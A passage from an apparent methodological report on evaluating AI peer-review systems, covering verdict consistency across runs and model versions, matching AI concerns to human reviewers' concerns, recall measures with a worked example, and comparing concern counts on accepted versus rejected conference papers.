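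The correlations near zero are misleading, as Jin partly acknowledges. Opus with the Liang prompt recommended acceptance in only 3 of its 144 reviews, and the published figures imply that these were for three different papers. So 45 of the 48 papers got the same verdict in all three runs, yet the correlation is −0.01. When verdicts vary so little between papers, a few stray ones can reduce the correlation to about zero. Jin mentions Fleiss' kappa, another agreement statistic, as an alternative, but it would be about −0.02 on these verdicts. Reporting the share of papers with a unanimous verdict as well would be more informative.

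On accepted papers, recall is less stable than the verdict for OpenAIReview and MARG. OpenAIReview finds only 9% of the official concerns on those papers, so its recall has little room to vary and the same caveat applies. MARG finds 31%, so its instability looks real. Concern-level measures such as recall are therefore not always more repeatable than verdicts, and they also need several runs.

Newer models also differ in how much their scores for the same paper vary. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), each model reviewed each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

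AI reviewers can look more consistent than people. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models that accepted the top 25% of papers agreed with each other more than the human committees of 2021 did, including when the two committees were the same model run twice. Fixing the share at 25% at least prevents a model from being consistent by rejecting everything. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references.

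### Changing the model version

Differences between runs are much smaller than those between versions of a model. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, before the conference had made its decisions. The review form has a four-point scale, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

Some model updates sharply lowered the share of papers the model favoured accepting. On 183 randomly drawn papers, that share was 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and 10% for Opus 5.5, from September. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that it had rejected. On 60 papers, the share favoured for acceptance fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Running the same version again on the main sample of 24 papers changed at most five verdicts. The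 OpenAI models stayed between 0% and 29% throughout.

Such a shift directly limits accuracy. If a reviewer accepts a share *s* of the papers and the venue accepts a share *a*, accuracy can't exceed 1 − |*s* − *a*|. ICLR accepted 39% of decided papers in 2026, which would limit accuracy to 77% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for Opus 5.5. It accepted 27% of all submissions, and with that rate the limits would be 65% and 83%, so which version has the higher limit depends on the acceptance rate used.

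Telling the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers didn't help. With this information, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the main sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

Part of the change is in the criticism itself. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the reviews and had Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each rate the remaining critiques. Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 one lowered the share of acceptances by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two raters. After a neutral rewrite that kept only the technical points, the critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the papers and judged 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's to be supported. An upgrade can therefore change concern-level results as well as accept/reject labels, so an evaluation should name the exact model version whichever it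 reports.

Model versions agree more on how papers rank than on which ones to accept. Guo also asked each model for a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. If each version instead accepts its own top 30%, the two agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when using their ratings. This increases agreement between the versions, but it didn't clearly bring them closer to the human scores.

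Verdicts shift easily partly because the models use so little of the scale. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and the cutoff for acceptance falls between those two ratings. Human reviewers gave a 1 or a 4 in 12 of 72 reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found a milder form of this on ICLR 2026 papers, using a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Their three models never used 0 or 10, while human reviewers used both. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, a single step separates the typical rejected paper from the typical accepted one.

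A compressed scale can also hide differences between papers that a model can detect. On 40 ICLR 2026 submissions with known outcomes, Guo measured how often a model placed an accepted paper above a rejected one, counting ties as half. The ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 49% and 51%, no better than chance, but the same models' percentiles scored 66% and 72%.

The model may also have memorised papers whose outcomes are known. Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 of the decided papers and accepted all 11, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn. Guo expected about five acceptances, based on the model's other verdicts. Opus 5.5 named the correct first author of 27 decided papers from their titles alone. Guo has therefore registered tests on up to 1,000 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions and will score them after the conference announces its decisions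 on December 16, 2026.

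## Splitting reviews into concerns and matching them

To compare two reviews of a paper concern by concern, an evaluator lists the criticisms in each and matches those about the same problem. Researchers have used language models for this since 2023. Jin's method adds a stricter rule for what counts as the same problem and a record of how the area chair treated each criticism from a human reviewer.

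### Earlier ways to compare reviews

*Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the Liang prompt, compared GPT-4's reviews with human ones for 1,709 ICLR papers and 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-4 also extracted the criticisms from each review, paired those that made the same point, and rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. Liang and colleagues kept only pairs rated 7 or higher, because the weaker matches didn't always agree with human judgment.

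Their main measure is the hit rate. If *A* is the set of criticisms in one review and *B* the set in another,

hit rate = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|,

which is the share of the first review's criticisms that the second review also makes. On ICLR papers, GPT-4 had a hit rate of 39% against a single human reviewer, while two human reviewers had 35% against each other. The figures for the *Nature* journals were 31% and 29%. At ICLR, the hit rate also varied with the decision:

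| ICLR papers | GPT-4 against a human | Human against human |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as talks | 30.6% | 23.5% |
| Accepted as spotlights | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| Rejected | 47.1% | 43.8% |

(The abstract of the 2023 preprint gives 43.8% as GPT-4's figure for rejected papers, but in the results that is the human figure.)

GPT-4 is long out of date, but the pattern still matters when choosing a sample. Rejected papers probably have more obvious flaws, which several reviewers notice independently. An AI reviewer can therefore seem to agree more with humans just because the sample contains more rejected papers.

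The hit rate gives every criticism the same weight, so a shared complaint about axis labels counts as much as a shared reason for rejection. Its denominator includes only the AI's criticisms, so it doesn't show how many human criticisms the AI missed.

Shin and colleagues compared the focus of reviews instead of their individual concerns. They labelled each strength and weakness with a target, such as the method or the experiments, and an aspect, such as validity or novelty. They then checked whether the human and AI reviews of a paper had the same pairs of labels. This comparison is good for finding patterns in what reviewers focus on. All eight models often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, while human reviewers did so much more often. GPT-4 showed a similar gap in the earlier study, where it commented on novelty about a tenth as often as humans did.

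However, these labels are so broad that a request for a second dataset and a warning that test data leaked into the training set could both count as "experiment, validity".

### The procedure

Jin's method has seven steps.

1. Choose papers whose meta-review explains the decision. Without the area chair's reasons, there is no way to tell which concerns decided the outcome. In the pilot, a language model did part of this screening, and a person looked at the borderline cases.

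2. Fix the version of the paper that the AI will read, and remove any signs of the decision, such as a "Published at" header. Then check that the file is still readable. Of the pilot's 48 downloaded PDFs, 15 had font problems that made pages partly or fully unreadable, and an early version of the redaction tool damaged three files.

3. Extract the official concerns. A language model starts with the meta-review, splits the human reviews into single issues, and merges those that several reviewers raised. It rates each concern's severity as it stood before the rebuttal. It also records how the area chair treated the concern afterwards, with one of seven labels: decisive blocker, unresolved, resolved, accepted limitation, dismissed, reframed as a feature, or not mentioned.

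4. Extract the AI's concerns in the same way, each with a severity and, where it applies, a decisive flag. If the review repeats a concern, keep one copy with the higher severity.

5. Match the two lists. The model restates each concern in one sentence and looks for counterparts in both directions. A concern can have at most two matches. If it seems to need more, it is too broad and the evaluator should split it.

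6. Audit the matches. A second model checks every match and every unmatched concern without seeing the paper's outcome or the AI reviewer's scores. Its corrections go in before anyone calculates results.

7. Compute the measures.

The first six steps produce what Jin calls a match graph. It has the official concerns on one side, the AI's concerns on the other, and lines between the ones that match.

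### The scope test

To decide whether two concerns match, the model asks whether fixing one would also fix the other. These examples are adapted from the ones that Jin gave the auditing model:

| Would fixing one fix the other? | Label | Official concern | AI concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, both ways | Exact | The paper lacks stronger baselines | The paper compares only with outdated baselines |
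| Only one way | Partial | No people judged whether the outputs are realistic | People should judge realism, correctness and safety |
| No, but the topic is close | Related | The paper uses only one metric | The paper gives no confidence intervals |
| No | None | There are too few test scenes | The paper compares only two methods |

Exact and partial matches count. Related ones stay in the graph as near misses, but the concerns they connect still count as unmatched.

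Two concerns are hard to classify when they overlap but neither covers the other. Suppose a human reviewer asks for more datasets and more baselines, and the AI asks for more baselines and significance tests. Fixing either concern would leave part of the other unfixed, so the pair fails the test in both directions and should be labeled related at most. But Jin also describes partial matches more loosely, as concerns from the same family that differ in scope, and this pair would fit that description. An evaluator needs to decide in advance how to label such pairs, because the line between partial and related determines which pairs count as matches.

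Three measures follow directly from the graph. For a single paper,

concern recall = official concerns with an exact or partial match / all official concerns

unmatched rate = AI concerns without an exact or partial match / all AI concerns

recall for treatment *t* = official concerns with treatment *t* and an exact or partial match / all official concerns with treatment *t*

The reported figures are averages over papers, so a paper with one decisive blocker counts as much toward the recall of decisive blockers as a paper with six. For a paper with none, recall is undefined (0/0), so the evaluator has to leave that paper out of the average.

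### A worked example

In this example, the conference rejects the invented paper from earlier, which proposes a rule for choosing training examples. The record contains six official concerns.

| | Official concern | Severity | Area chair's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The authors compare their rule only with random selection | Major | Decisive blocker |
| O2 | They test only one size of model | Major | Decisive blocker |
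| O3 | Each result comes from a single training run | Moderate | Resolved |
| O4 | The paper reports neither the time nor the memory that selection needs | Moderate | Resolved |
| O5 | The rule closely resembles an earlier one | Moderate | Unresolved |
| O6 | The axis labels are too small | Minor | Not mentioned |

The AI review also raises six.

| | AI concern | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The paper lacks a comparison with standard selection methods | O1, exact |
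| A2 | The results need repeated runs, significance tests and an error analysis | O3, partial |
| A3 | The paper does not report how long selection takes | O4, partial |
| A4 | The paper does not report how much memory selection uses | O4, partial |
| A5 | All the training text is in English | O2, related |
| A6 | Some test examples may also be in the training data | None |

A2 only partially matches O3 because it is broader. Meeting all of A2's demands would resolve O3, but repeating the runs would still leave the significance tests and error analysis undone. A3 and A4 are partial matches for O4 because each covers only half of it.

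Three official concerns (O1, O3 and O4) have a match that counts, so concern recall is 3/6, or 50%. O4 counts once, although two AI concerns match it. A5 and A6 are unmatched, so the unmatched rate is 2/6, or 33%. Matching can't show whether A6 is correct, but if it is, it could be the most important point in either list.

By treatment, the review finds one of two decisive blockers (50%), both resolved concerns (100%), and not the one unresolved concern (0%).

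If only exact matches count, recall drops to 1/6, or 17%. If related matches count too, it rises to 4/6, or 67%. Jin found a similar spread in a sample of 219 matched pairs across the 48 papers. Recall was 15% with exact matches only, 33% with partial matches added, and 41% with related matches added too. For decisive blockers, the figures were 27%, 58% and 72%. These figures don't describe any one of the six configurations, but they show that a recall figure means little unless the evaluator states which matches count.

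Recall also depends on how the extractor splits concerns. If it had listed time and memory as separate official concerns, recall for the same AI review would be 4/7, or 57%. Such splitting happened in the pilot, where a later quality check merged one paper's 16 official concerns into 14.

Review length has an even larger effect. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of human reviewers' concerns about a paper's weaknesses that an AI review also named. On 50 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of these weaknesses, while a human reviewer covered 27% of those named by the other reviewers. But GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for humans.

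To correct for this, Fichtl and colleagues calculated the average coverage for all possible selections of *K* weaknesses from a review, where *K* is the number that a typical human reviewer of that paper raised. If *m* of a review's *n* concerns match a particular official concern, the chance that a random selection of *K* includes at least one of them is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. In the worked example with *K* = 3, the chance is 50% for O1 and O3 and 80% for O4, so recall falls from 50% to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8)/6 = 30%. With this correction, GPT-5 was about level with the human reviewers. The recall figures from Jin's pilot have no such correction, though the reviews there were much shorter.

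### Which version of the paper the AI reads

Human reviewers judge the paper as submitted, but the AI reviewers in the pilot read the final, "camera-ready" version of accepted papers. They read rejected papers as submitted, except for six whose files didn't display properly. For those six, Jin used the last revision.

Area chairs treated 170 of the 670 official concerns as resolved. For 40 of these (24%), the fix was absent from the PDF that the AI read. The authors might, for example, have answered the point only in the discussion or added an experiment to a later version. An AI reviewer that raises one of these concerns has found a real weakness in the text it was given, so Jin counts the concern as a correct detection. An evaluator who looked only at the label "resolved" would count it as an error.

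For the other 130, the PDF already contains the fix, but recall still counts these concerns in its denominator. A reviewer can therefore gain recall by carelessly raising a problem that has been fixed, and loses recall by reading carefully and leaving it out. Pooled over all 48 papers, an AI that raised every official concern except these 130 would have a recall of only 540/670, or 81%. Removing them from the denominator would be better. Jin recommends something similar for concerns about the review process, such as the fourth blocker for Paper D.

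This mostly affects accepted papers, whose PDFs include the revisions. Five of the six configurations had recall 1 to 8 percentage points lower on accepted papers than on rejected ones, and the revisions may explain some of that gap. They can't fully explain such differences in general, because in the 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, two human reviewers also agreed much less on accepted papers, although both had read the same version.

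Shin and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out accepted papers, because OpenReview had only their camera-ready versions. But this makes it impossible to see how an AI reviewer behaves on good papers. Fichtl and colleagues instead downloaded the ICLR 2026 submissions before the revised versions appeared on the site, so their sample of 21 accepted and 29 rejected papers contains the versions the reviewers saw. This is the best solution, but it requires planning, since they report that OpenReview doesn't preserve the original files.

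Some evidence suggests that which version of a paper the AI reviews matters less than one might fear. Liang and colleagues found early preprints for 408 of their papers from the *Nature* journals. At least one human reviewer had raised 55% of GPT-4's points on the preprints, compared with 58% of its points on the published versions in the full sample. However, unlike current models, which read the whole paper, GPT-4 could read only about the first 6,500 tokens (very roughly 5,000 words), so it would have missed any fixes in the later pages.

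### How often the matches are right

Jin had GPT-5.4 Pro recheck 191 possible matches from nine papers that were not used to develop the method. This audit raised the share of correct labels from 75.4% to 88.5%, so anyone who uses the method without it can expect about one label in four to be wrong.

Two separate runs of the audit agreed on 96.9% of the labels. This figure measures the auditor's consistency, while the 88.5% measures its accuracy. If both percentages refer to all 191 pairs, the auditor got about 22 wrong, but the two runs disagreed on only 6. At least 16 pairs must then have received the same wrong label twice. A third run would probably repeat most of those errors, so only a comparison with human judgments can reveal them.

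In an earlier round of checks, Jin sorted the matching errors by type. There were 56 among 684 pairs, and 33 of them, or 59%, were cases of scope inflation. This happens when one concern contains the other plus some extra demands, and the matcher ignores the extras. In the worked example, it would mean labelling A2 and O3 as an exact match because both ask for repeated runs. Other errors came from confusing a narrow evaluation with a flawed evaluation method, or a badly written claim with an exaggerated one. (An error rate of 8% is hard to reconcile with the 25% on the nine papers. The two checks presumably counted errors differently.)

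Scope inflation may do less harm than its frequency suggests. If the matcher labels a partial match as exact, concern recall stays the same, because both count toward it. The six disagreements between the two audit runs are more worrying, because all were about whether a match was partial or related, and each can change recall.

After Jin added 13 examples to the auditor's instructions, including eight contrasting pairs that illustrate scope inflation, such errors fell from 21 to 6 in an internal test.

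Extraction can also go wrong before matching starts. Of the 54 lists of AI concerns that were checked, 51 were satisfactory and none contained invented concerns. But in one of the paper's examples, MARG's main point is that the tested agents are mostly incapable rather than safe, but the extracted concern is a request for more ablation studies, which test a system with parts removed. The request comes from elsewhere in the same review, so it isn't invented, but the example leaves out MARG's main point.

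Human matching isn't perfect either. Liang and colleagues had three people judge 12,035 pairs of criticisms without seeing GPT-4's answers. The people confirmed 78% of GPT-4's matches, and GPT-4 found 88% of theirs. On 800 pairs that all three judged, any two of them agreed 90% of the time on average. They had the simpler task of answering yes or no for each pair, so the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 88.5%. But it suggests that some of the remaining errors are on pairs where people would also disagree.

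### Models grading models

Language models carry out most of this method and also write the reviews it evaluates. In the pilot, a Claude model did the first matching, and Claude Opus wrote the reviews for three of the six configurations. The matcher might more easily recognise a point written in the style of its own model family, or misunderstand a technical detail in the same way as the reviewer. Jin chose an auditor model from another company and had a person rule on disputed labels and a random sample of the others, but acknowledges that the models may still share biases.

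In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measures how many problems the reviews of a paper have in common, using four models that each extracted and matched the problems for the same 510 papers. The average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, depending on the model. But whichever model was used, the measured overlap at ICLR rose by 7 to 10 percentage points between the 2026 and 2027 rounds. A difference between two groups of reviews is therefore easier to trust than the level in either group, provided the same model measures both. Gusev notes that agreement among models doesn't rule out errors they all make.

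One simple test is to match each AI review with the human reviews of a different paper. When Liang and colleagues did this with ICLR papers, GPT-4's hit rate fell from 39% to 4%, so most of the original matches weren't due to generic complaints that would fit any paper.

A second check is to rewrite reviews without changing their points and see whether the result changes. Gusev had a model polish the language of pairs of human reviews from before 2023, which raised their overlap by only half a percentage point. Models that score the quality of reviews might score a review higher for being fluent, so *Judging a Review by its Cover* proposes a similar test for them, using 4,044 rewrites.

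Language models may also have helped write some of the reviews treated as human. An AI-text detector flagged close to 45% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in Gusev's data, though it also flags many reviews that people wrote and a model only polished. Across the 2026 and 2027 rounds, two flagged reviews of the same paper shared more problems than two unflagged ones, by 4.5 percentage points. More than half of the papers in Jin's pilot come from ICLR 2026, so some of the official concerns that the AI reviewers matched may have come from a language model. Using older reviews would avoid this, but AI reviewers are more likely to have been trained on those.

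### Decisive blockers and resolved concerns

Concern recall counts all official concerns equally. To see which ones each configuration tends to find, Jin calculated recall separately according to how the area chair treated each concern. The table covers the 24 rejected papers, and its last column is the first column minus the third, in percentage points.

| Configuration | Decisive blockers | Unresolved | Resolved | Gap |
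|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang prompt, Opus | 68% | 47% | 48% | +20 |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 66% | 44% | 49% | +17 |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 37% | 34% | 25% | +12 |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 18% | 20% | 20% | −2 |
| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 24% | 29% | 33% | −9 |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 29% | 33% | 38% | −9 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures for decisive blockers, such as 22% for OpenAIReview.)

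The first three configurations found a larger share of the flaws that got a paper rejected than of those the authors resolved. The other three found resolved concerns at least as readily as decisive ones, which Jin calls inverted attention. But the evidence for an actual reversal is weak because the 95% intervals for decisive blockers are wide, at about 15% to 38% for the Liang prompt on GPT-4o and 16% to 48% for MARG. A gap of −9 points could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that these three showed no sign of favouring the decisive flaws.

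It is also debatable whether an AI reviewer is at fault for raising concerns that were later resolved. The AI reviewers saw most of the rejected papers as originally submitted, before any author response. Even if the authors later repeated their experiments and satisfied the area chair, the single training runs were still a real weakness in the submitted PDF, and an AI reviewer could not have known which flaws the authors would be able to fix in November.

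Comparing serious concerns with minor ones is a fairer test of priorities, because a reviewer can judge seriousness from the paper itself. Fichtl and colleagues used three levels of seriousness. GPT-5 covered 46% of the human concerns rated essential, 34% of those rated recommended and 12% of the minor ones. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open-weight model, covered 22%, 23% and 1%, so it raised few of the minor concerns but didn't favour essential concerns over recommended ones. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 20 computer architecture submissions and also found that recall rose with the severity assigned by human reviewers.

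## Comparing concern counts on accepted and rejected papers

An AI reviewer that can tell good papers from bad ones should find more to object to in the bad ones. An evaluator can check this without matching any concerns to the human reviews. It is enough to split each AI review into concerns, count them, and average the counts separately for accepted and rejected papers. The relative gap is then

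gap = (mean count on rejected papers − mean count on accepted papers) / mean count on accepted papers.

A gap of zero means that a reviewer raises as many concerns, on average, about accepted papers as about rejected ones. To judge whether a gap is small, the evaluator also needs the gap for human reviewers on the same papers. A percentage gap works better than a difference in the number of concerns, because AI reviews are often longer and a model that splits reviews into concerns may split AI reviews more finely. Splitting one reviewer's text into twice as many concerns doubles both averages but doesn't change the percentage.

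### Human counts move only a little

*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) compared 804 human reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2025 with reviews of the same papers by five models. About half of the papers had been rejected. A small Qwen model split every review into individual strengths and weaknesses. One of the five models, OpenReviewer, is a small Llama model fine-tuned on human reviews and is unrelated to OpenAIReview. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

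| Reviewer | Weaknesses, accepted | Weaknesses, rejected | Gap | Gap in length of weaknesses | Gap in number of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.24 | 5.93 | +13% | +21% | −15% |
| OpenReviewer | 5.95 | 6.54 | +10% | +9% | −9% |
| GPT-5 | 9.78 | 10.64 | +9% | +13% | −19% |
| Gemma 3 | 6.91 | 7.20 | +4% | +1% | −4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.30 | 4.36 | +1% | 0% | −3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.04 | 6.83 | −3% | +3% | −7% |

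Human reviewers list only 13% more weaknesses for rejected papers than for accepted ones, or about two extra weaknesses for every three reviews. So if an AI reviewer averages 10 concerns on accepted papers and 10.5 on rejected ones, that is weak evidence of poor judgment. Human reviewers must express most of their opinion of a paper in other ways, such as in their scores or in how serious they say the problems are.

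Some of the difference between reviews of accepted and rejected papers is in the strengths they list. GPT-5 lists 19% fewer strengths for rejected papers, a larger drop than in human reviews. Weaknesses make up 56% of the points in human reviews of accepted papers and 63% for rejected papers. For GPT-5 the share rises from 53% to 61%, so by this measure its reviews vary with paper quality about as much as human reviews do. DeepSeek's share rises only from 45% to 46%. The same model call can extract both strengths and weaknesses, so an evaluator may as well count both.

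The gaps are also quite uncertain. Żurawicki and colleagues give no margins of error, but we can roughly calculate them from the reported standard deviations. The human gap of 0.69 weaknesses has a 95% margin of about 0.6 either way, and probably more, because the roughly four reviews of each paper aren't independent. The margin is about 0.9 for GPT-5, Gemma and Qwen, and 2 for OpenReviewer. The true gaps for Gemma and Qwen could therefore be as large as the human one, or clearly negative.

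DeepSeek is the exception, with a margin of only 0.3 around a difference of 0.06. It writes four or five weaknesses for almost any paper. The standard deviation of its counts is 1.1, compared with 4.4 for human reviews. (That comparison is a little unfair, because the human figure also includes differences between people, some of whom write much longer lists than others. One human review contained 40 weaknesses, while the median was 4.)

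An evaluator would need roughly 350 accepted and 350 rejected papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.69 concerns for a reviewer whose counts vary as much as Gemma's. Reviewing each paper several times would help somewhat, but only by reducing the variation between runs.

### Counting only the serious concerns

A total count can also miss a difference in judgment. If a reviewer raises ten minor concerns about a good paper and ten serious ones about a bad paper, the gap in counts is zero even though the reviewer is very well calibrated. It is therefore worth also counting only the major and fatal concerns.

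Jin compared the severity of concerns on accepted and rejected papers and describes flat severity profiles as a recurring pattern in the pilot. For the Liang prompt on Opus, the share of concerns presented as reasons to reject was also nearly flat, at 49% on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones. Flat severity is more worrying than a flat total, because a reviewer who raises ten concerns about every paper could still use severity to show that some papers are worse.

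But the pilot has only 24 papers in each group. The Liang prompt on Opus raises 10.6 concerns per paper, so a gap of 13% would be about 1.4 concerns. If its counts vary from paper to paper as much as Gemma's did, the margin of error for a single run would be about 1.8 concerns, so the pilot could easily fail to detect a gap as large as the human one.

For three of the four systems, the severity labels also come from Jin's extraction step. A model reads the review and infers how serious each concern is meant to be. If that model tends to rate everything "major", the profile will look flat whatever the reviewer wrote. Jin therefore treats the exact figures as approximate and puts more weight on patterns that recur across systems.

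### Comparing the best papers with the worst

The widest published contrast between human and AI reviewers comes from Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*. They ranked papers by average human score and took the top 2.5% as good, the middle 2.5% as borderline and the bottom 2.5% as weak, excluding papers whose reviewers' scores differed widely. Five models then reviewed the resulting 1,683 papers, which came from two rounds each of ICLR and NeurIPS.

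The researchers counted entities, which are technical terms such as the names of tasks, methods, metrics and datasets. These are the averages for the weaknesses sections of the ICLR 2025 reviews:

| Reviewer | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers | Change from good to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 | +50% |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 | +5.7% |

The strengths sections of human reviews contained 42.5% fewer entities for weak papers than for good ones, while those of GPT-4o's reviews contained about 4% more. The other models and conference rounds showed similar trends.

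An entity count measures how much technical material a review mentions, which is related to the number of concerns but can differ a lot from it. In the invented review from earlier, the first concern is that the authors compare their rule only with random selection. If the reviewer had named the two missing methods, the entity count would rise by two without any new concern. "The main proof is wrong" is a devastating objection but contains perhaps one entity. Part of the 50% could therefore come from human reviewers being more specific about weak papers, which is also useful to authors but isn't the same as finding more problems.

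Choosing papers from the extremes also makes the human difference larger. If paper scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom 2.5% are on average about three times as far apart as the accepted and rejected halves of a sample split at the median. A 13% gap between accepted and rejected papers would then correspond to a gap of roughly 39% between the extremes. This is fairly close to 50%, so the two human results conflict less than they appear to.

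The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the reviewers whose scores put a paper in the weak group wrote the human reviews in which the researchers counted entities. A reviewer who gives a paper a very low score will usually explain why at some length. The AI reviews had no part in the grouping, so they don't get this advantage.

Papers at the extremes are still a good test of an AI reviewer. A small gap between accepted and rejected papers is excusable because many of them are close to the borderline, but papers from opposite ends of the scale are not. GPT-4o's 5.7% is therefore stronger evidence of insensitivity than a similar figure from an accept/reject comparison. It is weak evidence about current models, though, because GPT-4o, which the study highlighted, and the study's other four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3) are all dated.

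Concern about uniform AI reviews goes back further, to work such as ReviewCritique, a 2024 dataset cited by Li, Xiao and colleagues that used human annotations to study the deficiencies and diversity of AI reviews. The dataset is mostly of historical interest now, but diversity is useful to check alongside counts, because two lists of ten complaints can be identical or completely different.

### When a difference is not significant

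*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) ran an accept-versus-reject test on 600 papers (404 accepted, 196 rejected) from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. It compared human reviews with reviews from five AI systems, most of which ran on small models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

For each paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite extracted the flaws named in the human and AI reviews, discarded those it judged invalid, and merged the rest into one pool. It then labelled each flaw critical or minor. A reviewer's score is the share of pooled flaws it found. Human reviews scored higher on rejected papers than on accepted ones for both kinds of flaw, and the differences were statistically significant. No AI system had a statistically significant difference for either kind.

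The researchers conclude that the AI systems are "evaluatively invariant scanners", which apply the same standard to every paper. The results don't support a conclusion that strong. The table shows the differences for critical flaws in percentage points. A positive number means a higher score on rejected papers. The ranges are rough estimates calculated from the paper's standard deviations.

| Reviewer | Difference | Significant in the study? | Rough 95% range |
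|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +4.9 | Yes | 2.2 to 7.6 |
| Reviewer2 | +5.8 | No | 0.6 to 11.0 |
| SEA | +0.5 | No | −3.8 to 4.8 |
| DeepReview | −0.5 | No | −6.0 to 5.0 |
| CycleReviewer | −1.8 | No | −6.8 to 3.2 |
| TreeReview | −4.3 | No | −9.5 to 0.9 |

Reviewer2 has a larger difference than the human reviewers, yet only the human one is significant. The reason is that Reviewer2's scores vary about twice as much from paper to paper, with a standard deviation of 30 points against 16. At least part of the human advantage in consistency probably comes from combining several people's reviews of each paper, as the study did when it assessed novelty claims. (Reviewer2's rough range excludes zero because, unlike the study's test, it makes no correction for testing six measures at once.)

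A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, as they are for Reviewer2. Phan and colleagues note in an appendix that the AI shifts "lack statistical power". For TreeReview and CycleReviewer, however, the range excludes the human difference of 4.9 points, which is some evidence that these two respond less to paper quality than people do.

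To show that a reviewer is insensitive, an evaluator should decide in advance how small a gap would count as negligible, for example a quarter of the human gap. The claim is justified if the whole 95% range for the reviewer's gap lies within that limit. To show that a reviewer is less sensitive than humans, the evaluator should calculate a range for the difference between the reviewer's gap and the human gap, not just check which gap is statistically significant.

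Another problem with *PRISM*'s scores is that they are shares, not counts. Suppose the human reviewers find three flaws in an accepted paper and the AI finds four others. The AI's share of the seven pooled flaws is 57%. In a rejected paper, the human reviewers find five flaws and the AI finds five others, so the AI's share is 50%. The AI found more flaws in the worse paper, but its score fell because the human reviewers also found more. The AI's share can therefore stay flat even when it finds more flaws in rejected papers, as it should.

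The labels also add some noise. When 15 senior researchers repeated the judge's work on 25 papers, their agreement with it on severity was only fair, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The study also reports 100% agreement to within one level, but that is guaranteed because there are only two levels.

### What distorts the counts

The prompt can determine how many concerns a review lists, regardless of the paper's quality. If it asks for five weaknesses, most papers will get five. *PRAIB*'s prompt for NeurIPS papers set no number for weaknesses but asked for three to five questions, so an evaluator who counted those questions as concerns would find little difference between good and bad papers. The wording matters even when the prompt states no number. In *PRAIB*, replacing a short prompt with a more detailed one made the reviews 8% to 40% longer, depending on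 the model. All papers in a comparison should get the same prompt, and it should not specify a number of concerns.

The counts also depend on how finely a model splits each review into points. For human reviews, *PRAIB* instructed the model to keep a claim together with its supporting reasons and to split only independent points. For AI reviews, it gave much shorter instructions that asked for a split by logical arguments. GPT-5's lists are nearly twice as long as the human ones, and some of that difference may come from the splitting. The percentage gaps between accepted and rejected papers are more reliable, but only if the splitting affects both groups equally. The weaknesses in human reviews average about 165 characters each on accepted papers and 177 on rejected ones, so reviewers may include more in each point when they dislike a paper. With finer splitting, the gap in human counts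 might be closer to the 21% difference in total length.

The mix of conferences in a sample can create or hide a gap in concern counts between accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews listed an average of 6.08 weaknesses at ICLR and 5.10 at NeurIPS, a bigger difference than between rejected and accepted papers. If most of the rejected papers come from ICLR and most of the accepted ones from NeurIPS, the counts will differ even if reviewers pay no attention to quality. This mistake is easy to make because only 254 of the 5,540 NeurIPS 2025 papers that Żurawicki and colleagues could collect were rejected. An evaluator can avoid it by comparing within each conference or by taking equal shares from each, as they did.

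Giving the AI camera-ready versions of accepted papers should widen the gap between its concern counts on accepted and rejected papers, because the authors have already fixed some of the flaws. Similar counts for the two groups are therefore somewhat stronger evidence against the reviewer than they would be on the original submissions.

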